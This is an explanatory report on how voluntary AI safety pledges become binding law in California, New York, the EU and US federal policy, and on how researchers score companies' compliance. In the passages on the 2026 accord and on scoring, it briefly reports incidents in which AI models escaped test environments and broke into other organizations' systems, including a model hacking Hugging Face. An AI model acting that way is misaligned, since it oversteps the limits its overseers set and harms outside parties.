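# How AI safety commitments become law, and how to measure it

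## What counts as a commitment, a bill and a binding rule

AI safety commitments are public promises about how to build, test, release and supervise advanced artificial intelligence so that it does not cause serious harm. Companies, governments and legislators all make them, and governments and legislators often promise to pass laws. A promise counts as a commitment, or pledge, as long as no court or regulator can enforce it as it stands. A binding rule is a legal duty whose breach can bring a penalty, an order or a lawsuit. Translation means turning a commitment's content into a binding rule. It can be partial, because most pledges and statutes contain several provisions (single duties, such as publishing a document or reporting an incident) and a legislature can adopt only some of them. By early December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had enacted laws on the most capable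 AI models, but the US Congress had not.

The most capable general-purpose models are called frontier models, and pledges and laws define them differently. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to voluntary commitments covering models that match or exceed the most advanced ones (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, in the policy archive AGORA). Under that definition, the boundary moves whenever a better model appears. A company needs to be able to calculate in advance whether a law covers it, so legislators mostly define frontier models by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

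California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The strictest tier of the EU's AI Act starts at 10^25, but the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, can exempt a model above the threshold or add one below it, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A computer performing 10^18 operations per second would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach California's threshold and just under four months to reach the EU's. Both thresholds are total operations, but some accounts, including *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, expand "FLOPs" as operations "per second", which measures a machine's speed.

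Much of the legislation concerns the safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it will not accept and what it does when a model nears that level. CSIS compared nine state bills, codes and voluntary schemes, and all nine included a safety framework. They differed on third-party evaluation, meaning testing or auditing by a body outside the company. Under SB 53, a large developer must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators but does not have to use any, while Illinois's SB 315 requires outside evaluation.

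### From a statement to an enforced statute

The weakest instrument is a public statement. For example, after the King's Speech of July 2024, the UK government said it would place "binding requirements on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI. That statement gave the companies no legal duties, and ministers could drop the plan without breaking the law.

A signed voluntary pledge adds named signatories, an agreed text and sometimes a deadline, all of which make a failure easier to spot. The Seoul commitments have a deadline but no penalty, and no body is responsible for deciding whether a company has met them.

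A company's safety framework is usually more specific than the pledge behind it, but the company can rewrite it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026.

An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It binds the agencies only within the president's existing powers, and a later president can revoke it. Its effect on companies depends on what existing law allows the agencies to do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 supplied the compute threshold that most state bills later borrowed, as CSIS recounts. An order the Trump administration issued in June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement for giving the government access to models before release.

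A code of practice is a detailed document that companies may sign to show that they meet a statute's broader duties. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models works this way under the AI Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that signatories gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume a company following the code complies with the Act. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must still meet the Act's duties and demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

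A bill is a proposed statute before a legislature. It comes late in the sequence but has no legal force, so even a mild code based on a statute binds a company more than a strict bill does. A discussion draft comes before a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released one, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026 to gather reactions to a possible federal law.

A bill becomes an enacted statute when the legislature passes it and the executive signs it, or when it becomes law by another route, such as a veto override. The statute is in force once its duties apply to those it covers, which EU texts usually call "application". Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and its duties began on January 1, 2026, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a note by the law firm Goodwin. A statute is enforced when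 an authority uses its powers against someone, by demanding information, ordering a change, imposing a fine or going to court.

### How a bill becomes law, and where it can stop

In the US Congress, a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill and the chamber refers it to a committee. Many bills go no further. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that committees receive far more bills than they can handle, so the chair picks the few that get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a text and vote on it. A bill that gets out of committee needs time on the floor, which the majority party's leaders control in the House. In the Senate, a minority can prolong debate indefinitely (the filibuster), so a contested bill usually needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators. Both chambers then have to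 pass identical text. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

All of this has to happen within the two-year Congress in which the bill is introduced. An unfinished bill lapses when that Congress ends, and its supporters have to reintroduce it to try again. The present Congress opened in January 2025, so any AI bill it has not finished will lapse in early January 2027. Two years is also a natural period for measuring an enactment rate, the share of introduced bills that become law within a stated time.

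State bills follow a similar path under each state's own rules. In California, an ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, and the legislature has 60 days to override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. The governor has 12 or 30 days to act, depending on the time of year, and a bill neither signed nor vetoed by then becomes law, according to the California Department of General Services' *BILLS (AB/SB)*. In 2024, the governor vetoed SB 1047, the stricter forerunner of SB 53, after both houses had passed it.

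State laws can also be preempted, meaning that federal law on the same matter displaces them, sometimes years after enactment. SB 53 includes a clause that makes it inoperative to the extent that federal law preempts it, and it in turn overrides new city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. A president can order federal lawyers to challenge state laws, as President Trump did in December 2025, but preemption has to come from federal law, in practice an act of Congress or a rule made under one. The draft Great American AI Act would combine frontier AI duties with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development.

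An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. Normally, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose one. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then amend the proposal and must agree on one text within three readings. Much of the bargaining happens in trilogues, informal meetings of the three institutions whose results each institution must formally approve. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85% of the laws that pass do so by the start of the second reading. A proposal fails if Parliament rejects the Council's position at second reading or if the two have not agreed after three readings. It can also stall at first reading, which has no time limit.

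### One promise at every stage

At the Seoul summit, the companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The table shows the form that promise takes in each kind of instrument. The executive order row is hypothetical, but the others have real counterparts.

| Stage | What "publish a safety framework" amounts to | Who can act if a company does not |
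|---|---|---|
| Public statement | A company announces that it intends to publish | Critics, customers and investors, by persuasion |
| Signed pledge | A named company accepts a common text and a deadline | The same people, with a clearer case, and the host governments, also by persuasion |
| Company framework | The document exists, and the company can amend it | The company's own board and staff |
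| Executive order | An agency asks developers for their frameworks | The agency, if existing law gives it a lever |
| Code of practice | A signatory gives its framework to the EU's AI Office | The AI Office, under the AI Act |
| Bill | A draft duty to publish | Nobody |
| Enacted statute, not yet in force | A duty with a start date | Nobody until that date |
| Statute in force | A large developer must publish its framework and follow it | In California, the Attorney General |
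| Statute enforced | A developer pays a penalty or changes its conduct | The authority has acted, and a court may have ruled |

Older laws, on misleading consumers for instance, can sometimes reach the upper rows as well.

The content of the promise changes as it becomes law. In the EU, publishing a safety framework mostly becomes submitting it to the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories of the code give the office an unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, while the public gets summaries, and only where publication helps to reduce risk. As the online guide *Simple summary of AI safety laws* points out, the AI Act requires model evaluation and risk assessment, and the code offers the framework as a way to carry them out. The Act itself does not require a framework.

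In California, SB 53 turned the promise to have a safety policy into a legal duty to have one and follow it. A covered company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks that framework. The duty is narrower than the promise because it applies only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The developer also still decides most of the policy's substance. The framework must address ten listed topics, including risk thresholds and the security of unreleased models, but the developer chooses the thresholds and can change them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

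### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

Complaints that AI companies are "not bound" by their promises can refer to three different failures, and each has a different remedy.

Some companies have not done what they promised. By December 2025, twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments and twelve had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for on-device AI. A company can close this gap between promise and action at any time, without legislation. The same gap exists when a company publishes a framework and then disregards it, but that is much harder for outsiders to see.

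Other promises never become law, sometimes even when a company keeps them. The Seoul signatories also pledged not to deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below their own thresholds. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release and offered it only to vetted organizations, because the model was skilled at finding security vulnerabilities. CSIS judges that decision consistent with the pledge and adds that no authority could have compelled it. A competitor with the same model could lawfully have released it. An early version of New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models in the state, but the final text does not.

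The last gap, between enactment and enforcement, can be partly deliberate. The AI Act's duties for the most advanced models applied from August 2, 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. In the meantime, the AI Office relied on what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand information and access to models, require companies to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which matter because a regulator has to learn of a breach before it can use any of these powers.

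Critics see detecting violations as the weak point of California's SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This somewhat understates what the state receives. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Still, that information comes from the companies themselves, and SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework on its website, but it is harder to check whether its engineers followed it. An absence of lawsuits over this could mean good compliance or undetected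 breaches.

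## What AI companies have pledged and how well they have kept it

Three documents contain most of what the leading AI companies have promised governments about safety. Fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, sixteen signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and six signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI signed all three. Microsoft and Amazon signed only the first two.

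A company that breaks one of these promises faces no penalty, so outsiders have to check whether it has kept them. Academics have scored the 2023 commitments in detail, and METR has counted the safety frameworks that Seoul signatories published. Nobody can score the 2026 pledge yet, because its first deadline is December 31, 2026, but it is already possible to work out which parts outsiders will be able to check.

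### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Biden administration's AI commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight commitments. Companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means attacking a model on purpose to find dangerous behavior. They promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. They also promised to invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities, develop ways to mark AI-generated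 audio and images, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Finally, they promised to research risks to society and to apply AI to problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

The administration changed the scope between the first two rounds. The July commitments covered generative models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the frontier could therefore keep releasing models that the pledge didn't cover. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, so it applied to every signatory's next flagship. In both versions, the commitments that referred to particular models excluded those already on sale.

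The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) includes an end condition, which is unusual for a pledge. The companies intended their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the commitments. Congress has not passed a law on the same issues. A company could argue that California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act now covers some of them, but SB 53 does not address climate research or the marking of AI-generated images. On a plain reading, most of the 2023 pledge still applies.

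### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul signatories were a more international group. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *AI leaders pledge responsible tech development* (2024) lists Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, alongside most of the large American developers. Elon Musk's xAI signed at Seoul, although it had not joined the White House commitments.

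The most concrete part of the Seoul text was the promise to publish a safety framework. The copy in AGORA groups the commitments under three outcomes. Companies are to identify and manage severe risks, which includes monitoring whether their safeguards are adequate and adding new ones where needed to keep risks below preset thresholds. They are also to hold themselves accountable by assigning roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to the work, and to be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments.

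What a commitment requires depends mostly on its thresholds, which each company sets for itself. An article carried by Nordot, a news distribution service, identified this as a possible weakness at the time. Suppose that two companies have equally capable models. One has promised not to release a model that helps a beginner make a known pathogen, and the other has promised not to release one that helps an expert design a new pathogen. If both models can help the beginner but not the expert, only the first company has to hold its model back. Signatories also decide what words such as "sufficient" and "appropriately" require.

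In December 2024, seventeen signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments organised by a Chinese state-backed industry alliance (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). They promised to assess a model's safety before releasing it and to keep testing it afterwards, using methods such as red-teaming. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

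### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The newest pledge, known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, came out of a White House meeting between President Trump and technology executives. Trump signed it, along with Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

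It asks each company for four "layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces much of the wording:

- The company will "implement robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
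- It will "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- It will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- It will designate an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and see that the company fixes what they find.

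Recent incidents prompted the line about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Mascellino recounts that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments. This may be why the 2026 text covers training as well as deployment. The 2023 White House commitments focused on making products safe before public release, which is too late if a model can do damage during testing.

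Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised them before. Outside assessment of a company's controls goes further than the 2023 commitments, under which outside testers examined models. But much of the 2023 text has no counterpart in the four layers, which contain nothing on protecting model weights, inviting outsiders to report vulnerabilities, marking AI-generated content, applying AI to problems such as climate change, or reporting publicly on capabilities and limitations.

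None of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish an audit, or even a summary of one, which matters to anyone trying to judge compliance. Under the accord, internal teams and the outside auditor report to the board committee, which makes sure the company acts. The signatories nevertheless wrote that the arrangement would give the public confidence in the technology, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

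Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he announced no enforcement mechanism. His reason was that frontier models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. That is a reasonable worry about inspectors, but it applies equally to the auditors the accord relies on. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and its text leaves room for later legislation with the phrase "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

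### The deadlines agreed in December

The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed to some on December 3, 2026, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five items from the White House statement. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it aims to convene an independent board committee to review its compliance.

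Reports of the roadmap differ slightly. The White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes a process for internal controls that monitor models' alignment "around critical areas". The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the same date, but does not mention chemical threats, which the September text had listed with those two. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, the December statement does not define "critical areas", though the September list is the obvious place to look for a definition.

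Faisal also reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The Forum had six members when Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025, and xAI and Nvidia were not among them.

The table compares the three pledges on the points that decide how far anyone can hold a company to them.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
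|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 15 companies, and Apple in 2024 | 16 companies, and 20 by December 2025 | 6 companies and President Trump |
| Models covered | Generative models stronger than the signatory's own best (September text) | Models that match or exceed the most advanced | "Frontier models", without a definition |
| Typical verbs | "commit to", "commit generally to" | "will adhere", "should include" | "implement", "empower", "partner with"; in December also "form", "hire" and "will aim to" |
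| Dates | None for completing anything | Publish a framework before the next summit | None in September, five dated items since December |
| Penalty | None | None | None |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | An auditor whom the company hires, and a committee of its own board |

"Ensure" is the most demanding verb in the September text because it promises a result, not just an action such as hiring somebody. Taken literally, a promise to ensure that a company's models do not hack is broken the first time one of them does, and three of the six signatories had recently disclosed incidents of roughly that sort. In December the companies agreed to something easier, which was to announce by the end of the year a process for controls meant to prevent such access. A company can keep that promise even if one of its models later breaks into somebody's network.

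The promise about the board also became softer. In September the companies promised to designate a committee to oversee the controls and make sure problems were fixed. In the December statement, each company says it "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the end of January. In the passages that The Jerusalem Post quotes, "will aim" applies only to the board meeting, though Faisal applies it to the December measures in general. The companies "committed to" having internal standards, and they agreed without qualification to form the team and hire the auditor.

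On the whole, the dates are an improvement. "Partner with an auditor" could have stayed a plan for years, but with a December 31 deadline, a company that hasn't hired an auditor by then has missed it. The deadline covers only the hiring, though, and as Stan points out, there is none for finishing an audit. The board committee is supposed to meet within a month of the hiring deadline, so it may well review compliance before the auditor has any findings.

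### How researchers scored the 2023 commitments

The most thorough check on any of these pledges is the study by Wang and colleagues, who scored all sixteen White House signatories. Because the text gives no criteria for deciding whether a company has done enough, they broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, two to seven per commitment, each an excerpt from the original wording. The commitment on research into societal risks, for example, became four yes-or-no questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children.

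The researchers scored each of 16 companies on 30 indicators, giving 480 scores in total. A company scored 1 on an indicator if they found public documents from the company showing that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. They accepted blog posts, research papers, technical reports, product policies, safety frameworks and similar material that the company itself had released by December 31, 2024, but not press reports, leaks or outside analysis. They read each company's main documents, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed on each indicator, and checked the pages it returned themselves.

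The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company scored 100%, so companies could have documented most of the commitments in full.

Protecting model weights was by far the weakest area. Its three indicators cover cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The average score was 17%, or eight passes out of a possible 48. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight passes, and the other eleven companies scored zero.

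Companies that signed early did better. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all signed in July 2023. Inflection was the only other company to sign that month. Apple, which signed a year later, had the lowest score. If OpenAI scored 83.3% and the next five at least 60%, the remaining ten companies averaged at most about 47%.

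Wang and colleagues present the link between signing early and scoring higher as a correlation, which doesn't show that signing early made companies behave better. The July signatories were mostly the leading developers of the time, which had large safety teams and regularly published long technical reports. The six top scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and two of the 30 indicators concern having a forum or mechanism for sharing information, so membership probably earned points directly. Wang and colleagues also recommend that companies report what they changed because of a pledge, since outsiders can't easily tell what the companies would have done without one.

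### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

The simplest measure of the Seoul commitments is whether each company has published the framework it promised. In December 2025, METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories, or 60%. Even this measure requires a judgment about what counts as a framework. Including the IBM and Samsung documents would raise the rate to 70%.

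METR made its count in December, ten months after the deadline, so the rate for the original signatories includes any company that published late and is not the share that met the deadline. The rate also gives detailed and thin frameworks equal weight. Its main limitation is that it covers only the promise to publish. The promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds is more important for safety, but counting documents cannot test it. An outsider would need to know how the model performed in the company's tests, what the threshold was on the day of release and whether the safeguards worked.

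A count of frameworks will also become less informative about voluntary pledges as statutes require the same documents from the largest developers.

### What a score based on public documents can miss

A score of 0 in the White House study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Wang and colleagues say this themselves, and note that the companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. That commitment accounts for seven of the 30 indicators. On the other 23, a company could do everything it had promised and still score 0 if it published nothing about it.

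This matters most for model weights. Companies have a decent reason not to describe their defenses against thieves and dishonest employees, so the 17% average partly reflects what they choose not to disclose. The 40 failures could in principle include some companies with very good security. They also include companies for which the promise made little sense because, as Wang and colleagues note, some signatories largely do not develop their own models.

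DeepSeek, which was not part of the study, has reportedly tested its models for dangerous abilities, including self-replication and cyberattack, without publishing the results, according to Zhang and colleagues. A grader using only published documents would have to mark the company down for lacking a safety practice that it apparently has.

One fairer approach is to report a range. The lower figure is the share of items with evidence of a pass, and the upper figure adds every item with no evidence either way. For weight security, the range would run from 17% to as much as 100%. A range this wide is not much use for ranking companies, but it more accurately describes what outsiders know.

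The scores can also be too high, because vague promises are easy to keep, and widening the range upward doesn't correct for that. Almost any large technology company can point to a document showing that it advances privacy or AI safety research, and it then scores the same as a company that spends ten times as much. Yes-or-no indicators make this worse, although Wang and colleagues had good reasons to use them. The indicators reduce the scorer's discretion and let readers check each decision.

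The researchers relied on companies' own published accounts of what they do. This is fair in that each company controls its score, but it means that outside evidence of a breach cannot affect the result. OpenAI scored highest in the study, on evidence up to the end of 2024. According to Duball, *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that concerns among OpenAI staff about model security had gone unheeded months before one of its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. These events came after the study's cutoff, so they do not show that the 2024 score was wrong. But if the researchers repeated the study today under the same rules, they would have to set that report aside because it came from a newspaper and internal emails, even though such sources are the most likely to reveal a broken promise.

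The study is still useful. A low score is strong evidence of failure on public reporting, where the promise was to publish, but weak evidence of failure on weight security. A high score shows that a company has put its claims in writing, so journalists, employees and regulators can compare them with its conduct. The overall average of 53% is the easiest number in the study to quote but probably the least informative, because it mixes these different kinds of evidence.

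### A pass-or-fail test for the 2026 deadlines

The five items dated December 2026 show how the same problems will arise for the new accord. The table gives a possible test for each. The White House has not published criteria, so the tests use the strictest reasonable reading of the wording, and a company might argue for a looser one.

| Item and deadline | The company passes if, by that date | Could an outsider check? |
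|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety, December 31, 2026 | Named staff have a written mandate to check the controls on frontier models, and they have started work | Only if the company describes the team; a new name for an old team would look the same |
| Hire an external auditor, December 31, 2026 | The company has signed a contract with an outside body that covers its safety controls | Partly: the company or the auditor could confirm the hiring, but independence and scope depend on the contract |
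| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls, December 31, 2026 | A public document names the controls and gives a date for each | Yes |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, January 31, 2027 | Management has approved written standards, and they apply to models in training and in use | No, unless the company publishes the standards, and even then not whether staff apply them |
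| Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance, January 31, 2027 | Independent directors have met with compliance with the accord on the agenda | No, unless the company discloses the meeting; and because of "aim", a missed meeting is not clearly a breach |

Outsiders can fully check only the roadmap, because the companies promised only to announce it. The roadmap also does the least by itself to make a model safer. The internal standards come closest to affecting how engineers work, but they are the hardest to see. Each company also decides what "minimum" means, a weakness the standards share with the Seoul thresholds.

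Under the White House study's rule, which gives one point for each item that a company's public documents support, a company can outscore another that has done more. For example, by the start of February 2027 one company might have built a strong monitoring team, hired a demanding auditor, adopted strict standards and held a long board meeting about them, but on legal advice have published only its roadmap. It would score one out of five. A second company might have renamed an existing team, signed a small contract with a friendly consultancy, published a two-page roadmap, adopted a standard that changes nothing and convened its directors for fifteen minutes. If it had issued a press release about each step, it would score five out of five.

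Most of that distortion would be easy to remove. Each company could publish the auditor's name and the scope of the contract, the internal team's mandate, the committee members' names and the date they met. None of this would help a thief or a competitor much. An outsider could then check four of the five items reasonably well, all but the internal standards. After scoring the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues similarly suggested that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they had done under each commitment. On that schedule, a report on the 2026 accord would come out at the end of March 2027, but the companies have not promised one.

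## Making a pledge binding without a new statute

The companies that signed the September 2026 accord can miss its deadlines without breaking any law. Congress could change that with a statute, but other bodies can also give a promise legal force. A president can order agencies to use powers that older statutes give them. Agencies can sign agreements with developers, restrict exports and attach conditions to government purchases. Courts can apply the general law on negligence and deception. These routes are limited because each depends on either an existing law or a company's consent.

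### Biden's order and the Defense Production Act

About three months after the first companies signed the White House commitments of July 2023, Executive Order 14110 made part of their promise to share safety information with governments compulsory. It directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report on their training runs, the protection of their model weights and the results of their red-team tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

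Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from companies about industrial capacity that matters to national defense. The duty was only to report, so a company whose tests had gone badly could still release the model once it had reported the results.

President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump took office. Rescinding the order required only the president's signature. A later president could issue a similar order just as quickly, provided that Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force. Much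 of the act expires unless Congress renews it.

### Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

The Trump administration became more interested in reviewing models after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible order that would require models with major security implications to be proven safe before public release. The order Trump signed on June 2 was milder. A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

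Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps select. These partners may receive the model well before the public does, so the access period is not necessarily the 30 days before public release that some press accounts describe.

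The order creates no duty that anyone can enforce against a developer. Its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause prevents outsiders from suing the government to make it carry out the order.

Officials went through the resulting framework with companies on August 4, and the White House decided not to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Unnamed sources have disclosed some of the contents. The framework reportedly covers closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define which models count as state-of-the-art or what counts as such a risk, according to an unnamed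 source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The company's own employees would reportedly have limited access to a model during the review. If so, the framework would restrict internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier proposals ignored.

The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include the Chinese releases that worry US officials most. Smaller American developers complain that customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

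The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Without the text, researchers can't score the framework as they could score the 2023 White House commitments.

### Testing agreements with five developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, has testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dating from 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI dating from May 2026. The agreements put into practice the 2023 promise to let outsiders red-team models. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some covered unreleased models. Developers often supply versions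 with weakened or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what a model can do.

The agreements give the government information but, as far as NIST's announcement shows, no power to delay a release. NIST describes their purpose partly as "driving voluntary product improvements". The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships now reflect updated memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Agencies usually choose that form when they don't intend a court to enforce the terms. The Trump administration has already renegotiated the agreements to fit its own priorities, and another administration could do the same.

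Still, a developer that signs gives early access to the department that also runs export controls. In June 2026, that department forced two of Anthropic's models offline.

### The export directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 pm on June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that fast, so it switched off both models for everyone.

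The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that a particular export requires a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. None of those earlier letters was as broad as a restriction on every foreign national in the world.

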